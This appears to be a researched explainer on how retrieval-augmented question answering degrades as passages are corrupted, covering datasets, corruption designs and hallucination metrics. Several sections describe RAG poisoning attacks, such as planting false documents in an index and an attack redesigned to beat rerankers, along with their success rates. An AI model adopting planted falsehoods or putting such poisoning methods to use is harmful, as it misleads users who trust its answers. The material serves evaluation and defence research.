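# Question answering from corrupted passages: how to measure it, and how hallucination changes as corruption grows

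## How a model answers from retrieved passages, and where corruption enters

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search step fetches passages from a collection of documents, and a language model uses them to answer a question. This gives the model access to facts missing from its training data, such as a company's internal records or last week's news. Google's AI Overviews, Microsoft's Bing and many customer-support assistants work this way.

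Retrieved passages may be wrong because someone has tampered with them or because they are out of date, and a model that relies on them will then tend to give wrong answers. Researchers measure this effect by corrupting passages by a known amount and comparing the answers before and after. Readers can easily misread the results if they don't know how the system gets from question to answer, because a false sentence can reach the model by several routes, and the search step blocks only some of them.

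### From question to answer

*Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020) gave the method its name. The paper's system searched a December 2018 copy of Wikipedia, split into 21 million chunks of 100 words. An encoder, a neural network that turns text into a list of numbers (a vector), had processed every chunk in advance. It gives texts on the same subject similar vectors. The stored vectors make up the index.

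The query "When was the last time anyone was on the moon?" can serve to follow the steps. It comes from Natural Questions, a dataset of questions that people typed into Google, and Gu, Jedidi and Lin (2026), in *NanoKnow*, use it as an example. The right answer is December 1972, when the crew of Apollo 17 left the lunar surface. A typical system handles the question like this:

1. The encoder turns the question into a vector.
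2. The search step compares that vector with the ones in the index, often by the cosine of the angle between them, and returns the *k* closest passages.
3. A program pastes those passages into a prompt, along with the question and an instruction.
4. The language model writes an answer from the prompt.

*Retrieved But Not Reliable* (Tran, Dang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks and defences, summarises this process by writing the answer as *y = F(q, R(q, D), P)*, where *q* is the question, *D* the document collection, *R* the search step, *P* the instruction and *F* the language model. Any of these can be corrupted, but false passages affect *D* and what *R* passes to *F*.

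The instruction given to the model matters. *In RAG We Trust?* (Fasolino, 2026) used *k* = 3 and told the model to answer "based ONLY on the provided context", and to reply "Not enough information" if the context was insufficient. Other systems let the model add information from its training. Many systems also use a reranker, a second, slower model that rescores the passages from the first search and keeps only the best few.

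The 2020 system differed from most current ones in a way that bears on corruption. In one of its two versions, the model worked out an answer from each passage separately, and the system then added up the results:

*p(y|x) ≈ Σ p(z|x) · p(y|x, z)*

The sum runs over the retrieved passages *z*, and *p(z|x)* is the weight that the search step assigns to each passage for question *x*. A single false passage can therefore add at most its own search weight to the probability of a false answer. This limit doesn't apply to most current systems, which put all the passages into one prompt. In those systems, the effect of one false passage alongside two true ones depends on how the model processes them together, which only experiments can determine.

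### What the model knows without any passage

A language model can also answer from facts it learned in training. Researchers call these facts parametric knowledge because they are stored in the model's parameters. The usual way to test for this knowledge is to ask the question without a passage. *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters* (2020) named this task "closed-book question answering", and the model's reply is the closed-book answer.

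A model can answer many questions from memory alone. In Lewis and colleagues' comparison, a closed-book model with 11 billion parameters got 34.5% of Natural Questions exactly right, against 44.5% for their retrieval system, whose answer-writing model had only 400 million parameters.

Gu and colleagues used nanochat, a family of small models whose training text is public, and picked out the questions whose answers appear in that text, including the moon question. On this group, a nanochat model with 2.2 billion parameters answered 25% of Natural Questions correctly closed-book and 50% when it also had a passage containing the answer. On SQuAD, a dataset of questions about given Wikipedia paragraphs, the same model's accuracy rose from 17% closed-book to 72% with the original paragraph. The larger nanochat models' closed-book accuracy was more than twice as high on questions whose answer appeared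 in more than fifty training documents as on questions whose answer appeared in one to five.

A model can still draw on what it memorized in training when it is given a passage. Gu and colleagues found that even with the right passage supplied, models did better on questions whose answers had occurred in training. When none of the retrieved documents contained the right answer, the system built by Lewis and colleagues still got 11.8% of Natural Questions right. So if a model answers correctly despite a corrupted passage, an experimenter cannot conclude that it detected the corruption. The model may have memorized the fact, or the prompt may have included a second, clean passage.

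### One false passage, four replies

Suppose the search step returns three passages for the moon question. The first is a sentence that Gu and colleagues found in nanochat's training text: "No one has walked on the Moon since December 1972." The other two are made up for illustration. The second passage gives the dates of the Apollo 17 landing, December 11 to 14, 1972. The third names Gene Cernan as the last person to have walked on the Moon but gives no date.

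If we change the year in the first passage to 1976 and leave the other two passages unchanged, the model's reply will fall into one of four groups.

- **The truth:** "December 1972." The second passage supports it, and so may the model's memory.
- **The planted falsehood:** "December 1976." The model has adopted the corrupted statement.
- **Another wrong answer:** "April 2026", for instance. That is when four astronauts flew a loop around the Moon without landing, on the mission that Drake (2026), in *NASA’s Artemis II launched on first crewed moon mission*, describes. A wrong answer of this kind, found nowhere in the corrupted text, is called drift.
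- **An abstention:** "Not enough information."

A plain accuracy score lumps the last three together, although they do different harm. Someone who gets an abstention knows to look elsewhere, but someone given "December 1976" has a precise date and, if the system shows its sources, a passage that appears to confirm it.

### Where corruption gets in

**A false document added to the index.** Someone writes a new text and gets it into the collection. Zou, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *PoisonedRAG*, made this a standard security problem. They planted five texts per question in a store of about 2.7 million clean ones and got their chosen answer for 97% of the Natural Questions items they targeted. They report a 90% success rate overall. Tran and colleagues used the paper as one of the starting points for their survey, and MITRE now lists the technique in a public catalogue as *RAG Poisoning*.

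How easily an outsider can add corrupted passages depends on the collection. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026) points out that many RAG systems search a fixed set of known sources that few people can edit. An attacker in such a system is most likely an insider. A system that collects its text from Wikipedia or the open web has no such barrier.

The search step can be a serious obstacle for an added document. In *When Poison Fails After Retrieval*, Nie, Li and colleagues (2026) reran the PoisonedRAG attack on Natural Questions with GPT-4o as the answering model. The attack succeeded on 88% of questions with a plain search step, but on only 13% once they split documents into chunks and added a reranker. The rate fell because far fewer of the planted texts reached GPT-4o, not because the model had become better at resisting them. Such systems are not necessarily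 safe, since an attack the same researchers designed for the longer pipeline succeeded on 92%. The success rate of an attack that adds documents always depends on both the chance that the false text reaches the prompt and the chance that the model then follows it, so a low rate alone is not evidence that the model resists false text.

**A stored document edited in place.** Suppose someone changes 1972 to 1976 in a document already in the collection. If the system keeps the document's old vector, the search ranks the document exactly as before and returns the edited text. If the system re-encodes the edited text, the document's rank may shift, though one changed digit should not move it far. In-place edits therefore tend to reach the prompt whenever the original would have.

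**Text changed between search and prompt.** Fasolino's experiment concerns this case, and his examples are a compromised cache, a faulty rendering step and documents edited in place. The search has already finished, so the same passages arrive in the same order and only their wording differs. Any change in the answers must therefore come from how the model reads the passages. This makes it the cleanest design for an experiment, regardless of how often real attackers get into a cache. However, a system with a good search step may never show the model the false passages used in such a test.

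A collection can contain falsehoods even if nobody has attacked it. Clerks mistype numbers, and *RAGStress* (2026), a benchmark that deliberately degrades a document collection, includes numeric typos among its four kinds of corruption. Other records were once accurate but are now out of date. Lewis and colleagues tested their system on 82 political offices that had changed hands between December 2016 and December 2018. When asked who held each office, it correctly named the 2018 leaders 68% of the time with a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, and 4% of the time with the 2016 copy. They presented this as an advantage, because swapping the index updates the system without retraining, but the result also measures how an outdated index affects accuracy.

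The moon passages will decay in the same way. NASA hopes to land astronauts again in 2028, according to CBS News' *NASA says Artemis program adjustments improve shot at 2028 moon landing*, and a landing would make "No one has walked on the Moon since December 1972" false without any change to the text. Once a newer document exists, the search ranking determines whether the model receives the old version, the new one or both. The dataset's answer key can also go out of date. Natural Questions gives South Carolina as the answer to "Who won last year's NCAA women's basketball?", which is correct only for the year in which someone typed the question.

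After a 2028 landing, a model trained in 2026 would still have the old date in memory and would need to follow a newer passage that contradicts it. People want retrieval to make models do this. Following a tampered passage is the same behaviour, and the two prompts may look alike.

### Two meanings of hallucination

Researchers use "hallucination" to mean either an answer that the supplied text does not support or an answer that is false. *Sentence-Level Context Sensitivity as a Training-Free Detector of Unsupported Content* (2026) uses the first sense for RAG because such a system is supposed to answer from its passages. We can distinguish the two by calling an answer *faithful* when the supplied passages support it and *correct* when it is true.

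*The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) formally defines both senses for questions without passages, where the reference text is the dataset's answer key. It treats an answer as a set of claims. Under the faithfulness rule, an answer is a hallucination if it contains any claim that the reference doesn't support. The factual rule requires a claim that contradicts the reference or a specific detail, such as a name or date, that is false. If the reference is true, the rules disagree only about correct answers that add a true detail missing from the reference, such as "December 1972, by the crew of Apollo 17" when the key has only the date.

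When the reference is a false passage, the disagreement extends to the core of the answer. The table shows the four replies to the moon question, first with only the first passage corrupted, then with the year changed in both dated passages.

| Reply | Correct? | Faithful, one passage false? | Faithful, both dated passages false? |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 1972 | Yes | Yes, to the clean passage | No |
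| December 1976 | No | Yes, to the false passage | Yes |
| April 2026 | No | No | No |
| "Not enough information" | Makes no claim | Makes no claim | Makes no claim |

In the last column, the true answer is now a hallucination in the first sense, and the planted falsehood is a hallucination only in the second. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) openly accepts this consequence. In one of its examples, a document places the 2024 Summer Olympics on Mars, the user asks where the games took place according to the document, and the model answers Paris. The paper classes this reply as a hallucination even though it is true. That seems right for a question about what a document contains, but much less so for the moon question, since whoever typed it into Google wanted to know about the Moon.

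Results can reverse depending on which sense of hallucination is used. If a system always repeats its passages and every relevant passage has been falsified, its hallucination rate is 0% in the first sense and 100% in the second. A report that hallucination rises or falls with corruption is close to meaningless unless readers know which sense the researchers measured.

The factual rule of Valjakka and colleagues counts a contradiction of the reference as an error, which is reasonable when the reference is a trustworthy answer key. If the corrupted passages are used as the reference instead, the rule flags the correct answer, "December 1972", as false. Measuring correctness under corruption therefore requires a separate, uncorrupted answer key.

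## Preparing SQuAD and Natural Questions and corrupting the passages in steps

SQuAD and Natural Questions both have the uncorrupted answer key that a corruption test needs, because people took the answers from ordinary Wikipedia text. Because their questions came from different sources, SQuAD is better for testing how a model reads, and Natural Questions is better for testing a whole system, including search.

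### SQuAD

To build *SQuAD* (2016), Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues paid crowdworkers to read paragraphs from 536 prominent Wikipedia articles and write up to five questions about each paragraph. The workers then highlighted the shortest piece of the paragraph that answered each question (the "span"), which became the answer key. The dataset has 107,785 questions about 23,215 paragraphs. For example, one paragraph explains that precipitation "falls under gravity", and the answer to the question "What causes precipitation to fall?" is "gravity".

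Each SQuAD answer appears word for word in its paragraph, so a program can replace it with a false one. This works best for names, dates and numbers, which made up 52% of the answers that Rajpurkar and colleagues sorted by type. Most of the others were phrases such as "property damage" or "returned to Earth", for which there is no ready list of plausible false substitutes. In *Faithfulness-QA*, Ju, Wang and Zhang (2026) tried to replace the answer in all 87,599 SQuAD training questions and succeeded with 49,094, or 56%. In four out of five failures, their software could not match the answer to any named entity. An experiment built this way covers about half of SQuAD and does not test how models handle false explanations or descriptions.

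Every question in the 2016 version of SQuAD has an answer in its paragraph, so a model never has a good reason to abstain. *Know What You Don't Know* (Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, 2018) introduced SQuAD 2.0, which adds 53,775 questions that the paragraph cannot answer. Crowdworkers made sure that each paragraph contained a tempting wrong answer of the right type. For example, one question asks for the name of a 1937 treaty on whaling. The paragraph mentions the treaty without naming it, and just afterwards mentions the Bald Eagle Protection Act, which is the tempting wrong answer. For these questions, an abstention scores 1 and any other reply scores 0.

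These questions are a useful baseline. If a model replies "Bald Eagle Protection Act" when every word of the paragraph is true, some of its wrong answers under corruption will not be caused by false text. The baseline is slightly noisy, since 7 of the 100 "unanswerable" questions the researchers inspected did have an answer.

### Natural Questions

Kwiatkowski, Palomaki and colleagues built *Natural Questions* (2019) from queries of eight or more words that several people had typed into Google. They kept queries with a Wikipedia page among the top five results, and an annotator looked for the answer on that page. The "long answer" is usually the paragraph or table that contains the information. The "short answer" is a name, date or phrase inside it, or a yes or no. For "what color was john wilkes booth's hair", the long answer is a paragraph about Booth's looks and the short answer is "jet-black".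 Annotators found a long answer for 49% of the questions and a short answer for 36%. The dataset has 307,373 training questions, 7,830 development questions and 7,842 test questions.

In *Latent Retrieval for Weakly Supervised Open Domain Question Answering*, Lee, Chang and Toutanova (2019) made a smaller, open-domain version of Natural Questions that RAG researchers often use. They kept only questions with a short answer of at most five tokens (words or parts of words) and discarded the Wikipedia page that came with each question, so a system has to search Wikipedia for evidence. This version has 79,168 training, 8,757 development and 3,610 test questions.

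Lee and colleagues also explain why SQuAD is a poor test of search. Its question writers could see the paragraph and reused its words, so word matching usually finds it. Some questions barely make sense alone, such as one asking which AAA motoring club, besides the Southern California one, "chose to simplify the divide". On Natural Questions and two other datasets where the people asking did not know the answer, a trained search step beat word matching by 6 to 19 percentage points. A corruption test that searches over SQuAD would probably make the clean paragraph too easy to find, and so understate how often a false document displaces it from the results.

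In the open version, the passage that holds the evidence is not marked. Programs often pick any passage containing the answer string, which can be the wrong one. Lee and colleagues give the question "How many districts are in the state of Alabama?", with the answer "seven". That word also appears in a passage about Alabama being one of seven states that tax food at the same rate as other goods. An experimenter who changed "seven" there would record the passage as corrupted but leave the real evidence untouched. The original release is safer to use because annotators marked the evidence passage.

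### Finding the questions that need the passage

Models have been able to train on the Wikipedia text behind both datasets for years. *Enhancing LLM Evaluations* (Bradley, 2025) measured how many SQuAD questions they can answer without the passage. Bradley took 10,000 answerable questions from SQuAD 2.0, had GPT-4o write two wrong options for each, and posed the questions with no passage. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro both chose a wrong option on only 1,027 questions, which Bradley calls the "contextual core". Two models guessing independently among three options would both miss about 4,400, so these models either knew many of the answers or could tell which options were wrong. A quicker method, asking a model whether it needs the passage, did not work, because the model still beat chance on questions for which it said it lacked the information.

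For free-form answers, where lucky guesses are rarer, the procedure is:

1. Ask the model every question with no passage, and grade the closed-book answers.
2. Ask again with the clean passage, and drop the questions it gets wrong. The rest are the clean-correct questions.
3. Divide the clean-correct questions into those the model also got right closed-book and those it didn't.
4. Corrupt the passages for both groups in the same way, and report the results separately.

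Questions whose answers the model already knew test what happens when its memory and the passage disagree. On the other questions, the model has no remembered answer to compare with the false text, so a high adoption rate is unsurprising. These questions are also useful for catching faulty edits. If every passage is supposed to give a false answer and the model still gives the true one, then either the true answer remained somewhere in the prompt or the closed-book step missed something the model knew.

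One correct closed-book answer is weak evidence that a model knows a fact. In *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?*, Lou, Hu and colleagues (2026) built pairs of prompts to study conflicts between a model's memory and a passage. They kept a question only if the model met two conditions. It had to answer correctly in the original wording and in four paraphrases, and it had to give the planted answer once it saw the false passage. The second condition suited their purpose, which was to study the model's internal activity, but a fooled rate measured on questions chosen this way would be 100% by construction.

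The choice of filtering model also matters. If each model filters its own questions, the results describe that model well, but different models are tested on different questions, so their scores aren't comparable. If one model filters for all the models, it starts at a disadvantage because the set consists of questions it failed. Bradley saw this disadvantage in the two filtering models on heavily garbled text. When comparing models, I would filter with a separate model if a strong enough one is available.

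The outdated answers in Natural Questions also cause scoring errors when passages are corrupted. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (Setiawan, 2026) edits the passages for a sample of 500 Natural Questions items, one of which asks who is the president of India "in present time". The answer key gives Ram Nath Kovind, who left office in 2022, and the edited passage names Jaime Jarrín. A model that ignored the false name and correctly replied "Droupadi Murmu" would match neither, so the scoring would count its answer as a hallucination. Questions whose answers change over time should be removed before the experiment starts.

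### Two early designs: swapping the answer and adding a distractor

Most current edits on Natural Questions descend from Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*. Their program finds questions whose answer is a person, date, number, organization or location, and replaces every mention of that answer in the passage. In one example, the question is who the US fought in World War I, and the edited passage reads "The United States declared war on Taiwan on April 6, 1917". They tried four kinds of replacement:

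- another answer of the same type from the same dataset;
- an answer of a different type, so that the United Nations guards the gates of heaven instead of Saint Peter;
- an entity of the same type with a chosen level of popularity on Wikipedia;
- another name for the same thing, such as "Simon Peter", which changes the wording but not the fact.

The last kind is a useful control. If a model's answers become unstable even when "Saint Peter" turns into "Simon Peter", some of the damage from a false swap comes from changing the text at all, rather than from making it false. Longpre and colleagues' models, which were small by today's standards, gave neither the original answer nor the substitute at least 15% of the time after such a swap, on questions they had first answered correctly.

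NQ-Swap, a set of swapped Natural Questions passages, comes from this work. *Dynamic Attention-Guided Context Decoding for Mitigating Context Faithfulness Hallucinations* (2025) lists 4,746 examples in the release it used, and Lou and colleagues still use NQ-Swap as one of their two main benchmarks. Each question has one passage with every mention of the answer replaced, so the whole set has the same level of corruption. To measure performance at several levels, an experimenter has to mix these passages with clean ones or redo the edits.

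In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, Jia and Liang (2017) added one sentence to the end of each SQuAD paragraph that resembled the question but was about something else. For example, the answer to "What city did Tesla move to in 1880?" is Prague, and the added sentence was "Tadakatsu moved to the city of Chicago in 1881." Crowdworkers removed sentences that contradicted the correct answer. The average F1 score, which measures word overlap with the answer key, fell from 75% to 36% across sixteen models. People's F1 score fell only from 92.6% to 89.2% when they were shown a paragraph with a randomly chosen sentence of this kind.

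The two designs test different abilities. After a full swap, the passage supports only the false answer, so a careful reader with no outside knowledge would give it. After Jia and Liang's addition, the same reader should still answer "Prague", so "Chicago" is a reading error. A score that pools the two kinds of question is hard to interpret.

### What to change in a passage

An experimenter can corrupt a passage in more ways than these two. The table shows six kinds of change to the sentence "Gene Cernan was the last person to walk on the Moon, in December 1972."

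| Change | Example | What it isolates | How it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity | "John Glenn was the last person…" | Whether the model repeats the name in the passage or one it remembers | The new name doesn't fit, or part of the old one survives |
| Number or date | "…in December 1976." | The same, with an error of measurable size | The new date clashes with others nearby |
| Negation | "Gene Cernan was not the last person…" | Whether the model takes account of "not" | The true name is still there, and no false answer has replaced it |
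| Whole statement | "Crews kept landing on the Moon until 1976." | The response to a fluent false account | Several facts change at once |
| Spelling | "Gnee Cenran wsa the lsat presno…" | The ability to read damaged text | The damage may miss the answer, or remove it completely |
| Relevance | "The Moon is smaller than Earth." | The response to missing evidence | The replacement passage may state the answer in other words |

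Only some of these corruptions introduce a specific wrong answer that a model could adopt. Negated, misspelled or irrelevant passages usually don't, so the experimenter can't measure an adoption rate and has to rely on the fooled rate and how it divides into abstentions and drift. Tran and colleagues note in their survey that spelling errors can also disrupt the search. If a passage drops out of the results, it no longer tests how well the model reads it.

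Entity swaps are the most closely inspected type of corruption. Setiawan's program first shifts years by 10, 20 or 30 and other whole numbers by 10 to 30%, and replaces names with others of the same type from the rest of the dataset. It then removes other forms of the true answer and checks that the answer string is gone. Only 202 of the 500 Natural Questions items remained after this process. With the clean passage, models scored 22.6 percentage points higher on these items than on the excluded ones. Because the remaining items were easier than average, a fooled rate measured on them may not hold for the whole dataset.

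Setiawan then read 200 of the edited passages, half from Natural Questions and half from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions need two passages. Of these, 59% read naturally, 28% were awkward or held a clue to the true answer, and 13% were broken. One edit named Linda Warren as the football coach who had overtaken another coach's record, but left the true coach's surname in "Shula retired". Another turned the National Broadcasting Company into "the Pakistan Navy (NBC)". A third changed a war between Indonesia and the Dutch Empire into one between Indonesia and Samuel Adams Brewery. In this sample, 41% of the edits that swapped organizations were broken, compared with about 10% of those that swapped people or locations.

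On average, models answered from the misleading passages 33.0% of the time, and 34.1% when the broken edits were left out. The broken edits seem to have made models only slightly less likely to answer from those passages.

A program that checks only its own substitutions can miss errors. Ju and colleagues report that all 200 passages in their automated audit passed, including a check that the original entity was gone. But their software sometimes matches an answer to a longer name that contains it. The audit then searches for the longer name, so it could miss a surname used alone elsewhere in the passage. Their table of examples includes a question about the rufiyaa, from the TriviaQA half of the dataset, with Sri Lanka as the new answer, but the supposedly modified text still reads "the currency of the Maldives". This is either a misprint or a failed edit, and anyone reusing the data should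 find out which. Replacing every mention can also make a passage implausible, as in one that mentions both the "Amritsar White Sox" and "Amritsar, Illinois".

### How many passages, how much of each, and how false

The simplest way to control the amount of corruption is to vary the number of corrupted passages in the prompt. *Magic Mushroom* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark for this, built from 7,468 Natural Questions items and 3,925 HotpotQA items. Each prompt holds ten passages, and the experimenter chooses what share of them is bad, from 0 to 100%. The bad passages can be false on the key point, poor in quality, on topic but unhelpful, or unrelated.

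In a design like this, each bad passage replaces a good one, so if accuracy falls, we can't tell whether the false text misled the model or the true text became too scarce. A parallel run that replaces good passages with unrelated ones separates the two effects, because it removes the same amount of true text without adding false text. Zhang and colleagues made their ten good passages by having GPT-4 reword the original, so all ten passages in an uncorrupted prompt give the answer. An ordinary search would rarely return such consistent evidence.

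Labels for corruption levels can also mislead. Setiawan's "Q50" condition keeps three of the five passage slots for evidence, although its name suggests that half the evidence is missing. On Natural Questions, where each item has a single evidence passage, all three slots contain the same text. Exact-match accuracy fell only slightly, from 56.9% to 54.9% of answered questions, as one would expect when the answer still appears three times.

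Partial corruption is worth testing separately because models respond to it differently than to full corruption. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) reports that when only some of the retrieved passages contained the substitute answer, models tended to give the original one. Even when every passage was altered, about 2 to 15% of answers still came from memory.

Corruption can also be increased within a passage by changing one mention of the answer, then two, and so on. This isolates the effect of a text that contradicts itself. It works only for passages that mention the answer more than once, because a passage with a single mention has no level between 0% and 100%. The same questions should appear at every level, since including single-mention passages only at the two extremes would mean comparing results from different sets of questions.

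The severity of each corruption is a separate choice, and it is easy to confuse with bad grammar. When Longpre and colleagues swapped in answers of the wrong type, people judged only 16% of the edits grammatical, against 84% for swaps of the same type. A model may reject a wrong-type answer because it is false or because the sentence reads oddly. Changing dates and numbers avoids this problem, because "1976" and "2072" fit the same sentence equally well.

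The last choice is how to write the edits. Rules are easy to run and repeatable, and they leave a record of exactly what changed, but they can produce nonsensical sentences, such as the one about the brewery at war with Indonesia. A language model writes more natural text and can fix the surrounding sentences, but it may also add a hedge, correct the planted error or change a second fact unprompted. Zhang and colleagues had both GPT-4 and people check their model's rewordings. GPT-4 also graded the answers in their experiments, so any blind spot it has could affect both the data and the scores. For a first experiment, I would use rules, restrict them to dates and numbers, and read a sample of the edited passages.

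### One passage at four doses

The following passage is made up in the style of SQuAD:

> Apollo 17 was the last mission to land people on the Moon. It launched on December 7, 1972. Gene Cernan and Harrison Schmitt spent three days on the surface and left on December 14, 1972. No one has walked on the Moon since 1972, three years after the first landing in 1969.

The question is "In what year did people last walk on the Moon?" The answer key gives 1972, and the false year planted in the passage is 1976. The correct year appears three times, so there are four possible doses, from zero to three replacements.

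| Requested dose | Launch | Departure | Last sentence | "1972" in text | "1976" in text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 3 | 1972 | 1972 | 1972 | 3 | 0 |
| 1 of 3 | 1972 | 1972 | 1976 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 of 3 | 1972 | 1976 | 1976 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 of 3 | 1976 | 1976 | 1976 | 0 | 3 |

The last two columns show whether each edit was made correctly. If *m* is the number of true mentions before the edit and *m′* the number after it, the applied dose is *1 − m′/m*. With one of three mentions changed, this gives 1 − 2/3, or a third, as requested. The count of "1976" confirms that the program inserted the false answer and didn't just delete the true one.

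The order of the edits matters. If we had changed the launch date first, the first dose would still have been one third, but both sentences that answer the question would have remained true. At two thirds, the astronauts launch in 1972, spend three days on the Moon and leave in 1976. This error is more obvious than any at the full dose, where the three dates agree. A model might therefore do better at two thirds than at one third, because the contradiction is easier to see.

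At the full dose, the passage passes the string check because "1972" no longer appears, but readers can still work out the date. The last sentence puts the final moonwalk three years after the first landing in 1969. To remove this clue, we have to change "three years" to "seven years" and leave the "three days" on the surface unchanged. The best way to catch such leftovers is to ask a person to answer from the edited passage alone. Longpre and colleagues did this for their same-type swaps, and people picked out the planted answer 82% of the time. Even on the original passages, they picked out the right answer only 91% of the time.

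Researchers should count the edits in the finished prompt rather than in the file of edited passages, because programs often cut long contexts (Setiawan's cuts them at 1,500 tokens) and an edited sentence near the end may never reach the model. The amount of corruption applied can also differ from the amount requested for more ordinary reasons, as it did in Fasolino's experiment.

The count must also include every passage in the prompt. Suppose the search returns our fully edited passage and two clean ones that each give the year once. The prompt originally had five true mentions and now has two, so the applied dose is 60% of the mentions but only one passage in three. The results should report both figures, since a reader who sees only one could easily mistake it for the other.

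## Deciding what counts as a hallucinated answer

To calculate a hallucination rate, the experimenter has to decide whether each answer matches the truth or the planted falsehood, then which answers count as failures and what number to divide them by. These choices can change the rate by tens of percentage points for the same answers.

### Comparing an answer with the key

Exact match converts text to lowercase and removes punctuation and articles, then scores an answer 1 if it is identical to the answer key and 0 otherwise. Many SQuAD questions have answers from several people, and a model gets its highest score against any of them, according to *MeeQA* (2023), a later dataset that borrows SQuAD's scoring.

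Token F1 gives partial credit for shared words:

*precision = shared words / words in the answer*

*recall = shared words / words in the key*

*F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)*

Suppose the key to the moon question is "December 1972" and the model replies "December 1976". One of the two words matches, so precision, recall and F1 are all 0.5. If the model instead replies "The last moonwalk was in December 1972", the program drops "The", and two of the remaining six words match the key. Precision is 1/3, recall is 1, and F1 is again 0.5. The planted falsehood and the correct sentence therefore get the same F1, and both get 0 on exact match.

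Rajpurkar and colleagues used F1 for systems that copy a span from a paragraph, where a partial match usually means the system copied a word too many or too few. F1 works poorly for corruption tests because a planted date or name often shares words with the true one. Fasolino withdrew a hallucination measure based on word overlap.

Most papers on attacks use substring matching, which checks whether the answer contains a given string. Zou and colleagues chose it because exact match treats "Sam Altman" and "The CEO of OpenAI is Sam Altman" as different answers. The other common method is a model judge, a second language model that reads the question, the key and the answer, and returns a verdict.

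Whatever the method, a corruption test needs to compare each answer with both the truth and the planted falsehood. Comparing answers only with the truth can't separate adoption of the falsehood from drift to some other wrong answer.

### One set of answers, six rates

Suppose a system gets 100 clean-correct questions, and every passage it receives supports a planted falsehood. It repeats the falsehood 40 times (*f*), gives some other wrong answer 15 times (*d*, for drift), abstains 25 times (*a*) and gives the true answer from memory 20 times (*t*). The table uses these letters for the counts and *n* for their total. Its last two columns show what happens if we change the system so that 20 of the 40 repeated falsehoods become abstentions, or become true answers from memory.

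| Measure | Formula | Original system | 20 more abstentions | 20 more true answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success or adoption rate | *f / n* | 40% | 20% | 20% |
| Fooled rate | *(f + d + a) / n* | 80% | 80% | 60% |
| False assertions, all replies | *(f + d) / n* | 55% | 35% | 35% |
| False assertions, committed answers | *(f + d) / (f + d + t)* | 73% | 64% | 47% |
| Answers the passages don't support | *(d + t) / n* | 35% | 35% | 55% |
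| The same, plus abstentions | *(d + t + a) / n* | 60% | 80% | 80% |

We could justify reporting any of these as the system's hallucination rate. Someone worried about attackers would choose 40%, and someone worried about users being misled would choose 55%. A user who has received a definite answer needs the 73%, since that is the chance that the answer is false. The 35% follows from defining hallucination as text that the passages don't support, and it includes the 20 true answers. If the passages contain an answer, even a false one, we could also count an abstention as unfaithful, which gives 60%. The 80% counts every question that the system answered correctly before the corruption but not after it, although calling the 25 abstentions hallucinations is a loose use of the word.

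The choice of definition also determines which changes look like improvements. Turning 20 falsehoods into abstentions halves the attack success rate and leaves the fooled rate unchanged. Turning the same 20 falsehoods into true answers doubles the number of correct replies but raises the share of unsupported answers from 35% to 55%. If a paper reported only that share, the system would seem to hallucinate more after the change.

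The adoption rate and the attack success rate are equal here because every false passage reached the model. In a full system, the search step may block some false passages, so researchers should measure the adoption rate on prompts that contain the falsehood and the attack success rate on all targeted questions.

"All targeted questions" usually includes some that the system gets wrong even without an attack. Zou and colleagues' system answered only 70% of its targeted Natural Questions items correctly with no attack, so their 97% attack success rate must include questions it already got wrong. That rate measures how much control an attacker has over the output. A fooled rate, which uses only clean-correct questions, would measure how many correct answers the attack replaced with wrong ones.

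A model's answer can also contain the attacker's target string without any attack, which can make an attack seem more successful than it was. In *Prevented is Not Protected*, Dahal and Xiong (2026) gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct 100 HotpotQA questions with clean passages, and 17 of its answers already contained the string that the attacker would later try to plant. With one planted passage per question, 60 answers contained the string, including 46 to questions whose clean answers had not. An attack success rate should therefore be reported with the rate for clean passages.

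### What attack success leaves out

Lee and Kim's *A Failure-Mode Benchmark for Polymorphic Sybil Poisoning in RAG* (2026) sorts every answer into the four groups used here. It calls the planted falsehood a "hijack" and the true answer "gold". The main test uses 2,982 questions from HotpotQA and Natural Questions, each with six false passages that support the same wrong answer. Five models answered the questions: Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-72B, Llama-3.1-70B, GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-4o-mini.

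Each model answered every question under three conditions, always with ten passages in the prompt:

- **Clean:** the search returns genuine Wikipedia passages only.
- **Attack:** the six false passages compete with genuine ones for the ten places. On average about four get in.
- **Forced exposure:** the experimenters fill the ten places themselves, with six false passages, two that support the true answer and two others. Differences in search can no longer affect the result.

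Under attack, the models gave the planted answer 15% to 22% of the time. Abstention and drift together made up 47% to 66% of answers, and Lee and Kim present these as the answers that attack success and accuracy don't capture. The false passages don't account for all of them, because the same two groups already made up 52% to 71% of answers with clean passages. The attack reduced abstention by 2 to 12 percentage points and raised drift by 1 to 5.

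The clean-correct questions show the damage better. The table gives their results under forced exposure for three of the models, where the stronger of the two search systems had supplied the clean passages. The fooled rates and false assertions are sums of Lee and Kim's figures.

| Model | Still correct | Planted falsehood | Abstention | Drift | Fooled rate | False assertions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
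| Qwen2.5-72B | 30.4% | 26.2% | 31.4% | 12.0% | 69.6% | 38.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 29.1% | 26.6% | 17.3% | 27.1% | 70.9% | 53.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 22.9% | 26.9% | 39.0% | 11.1% | 77.1% | 38.0% |

Qwen2.5-72B and GPT-OSS-120B are nearly tied on both attack success and the fooled rate, but GPT-OSS-120B made a false statement on over half of the questions, compared with 38% for Qwen2.5-72B. The contrast is similar over all 2,982 questions. Qwen2.5-72B gave the planted answer on 21.2%, abstained on 36.0% and drifted on 23.8%, while GPT-OSS-120B gave the planted answer on 21.0%, abstained on 19.5% and drifted on 41.0%.

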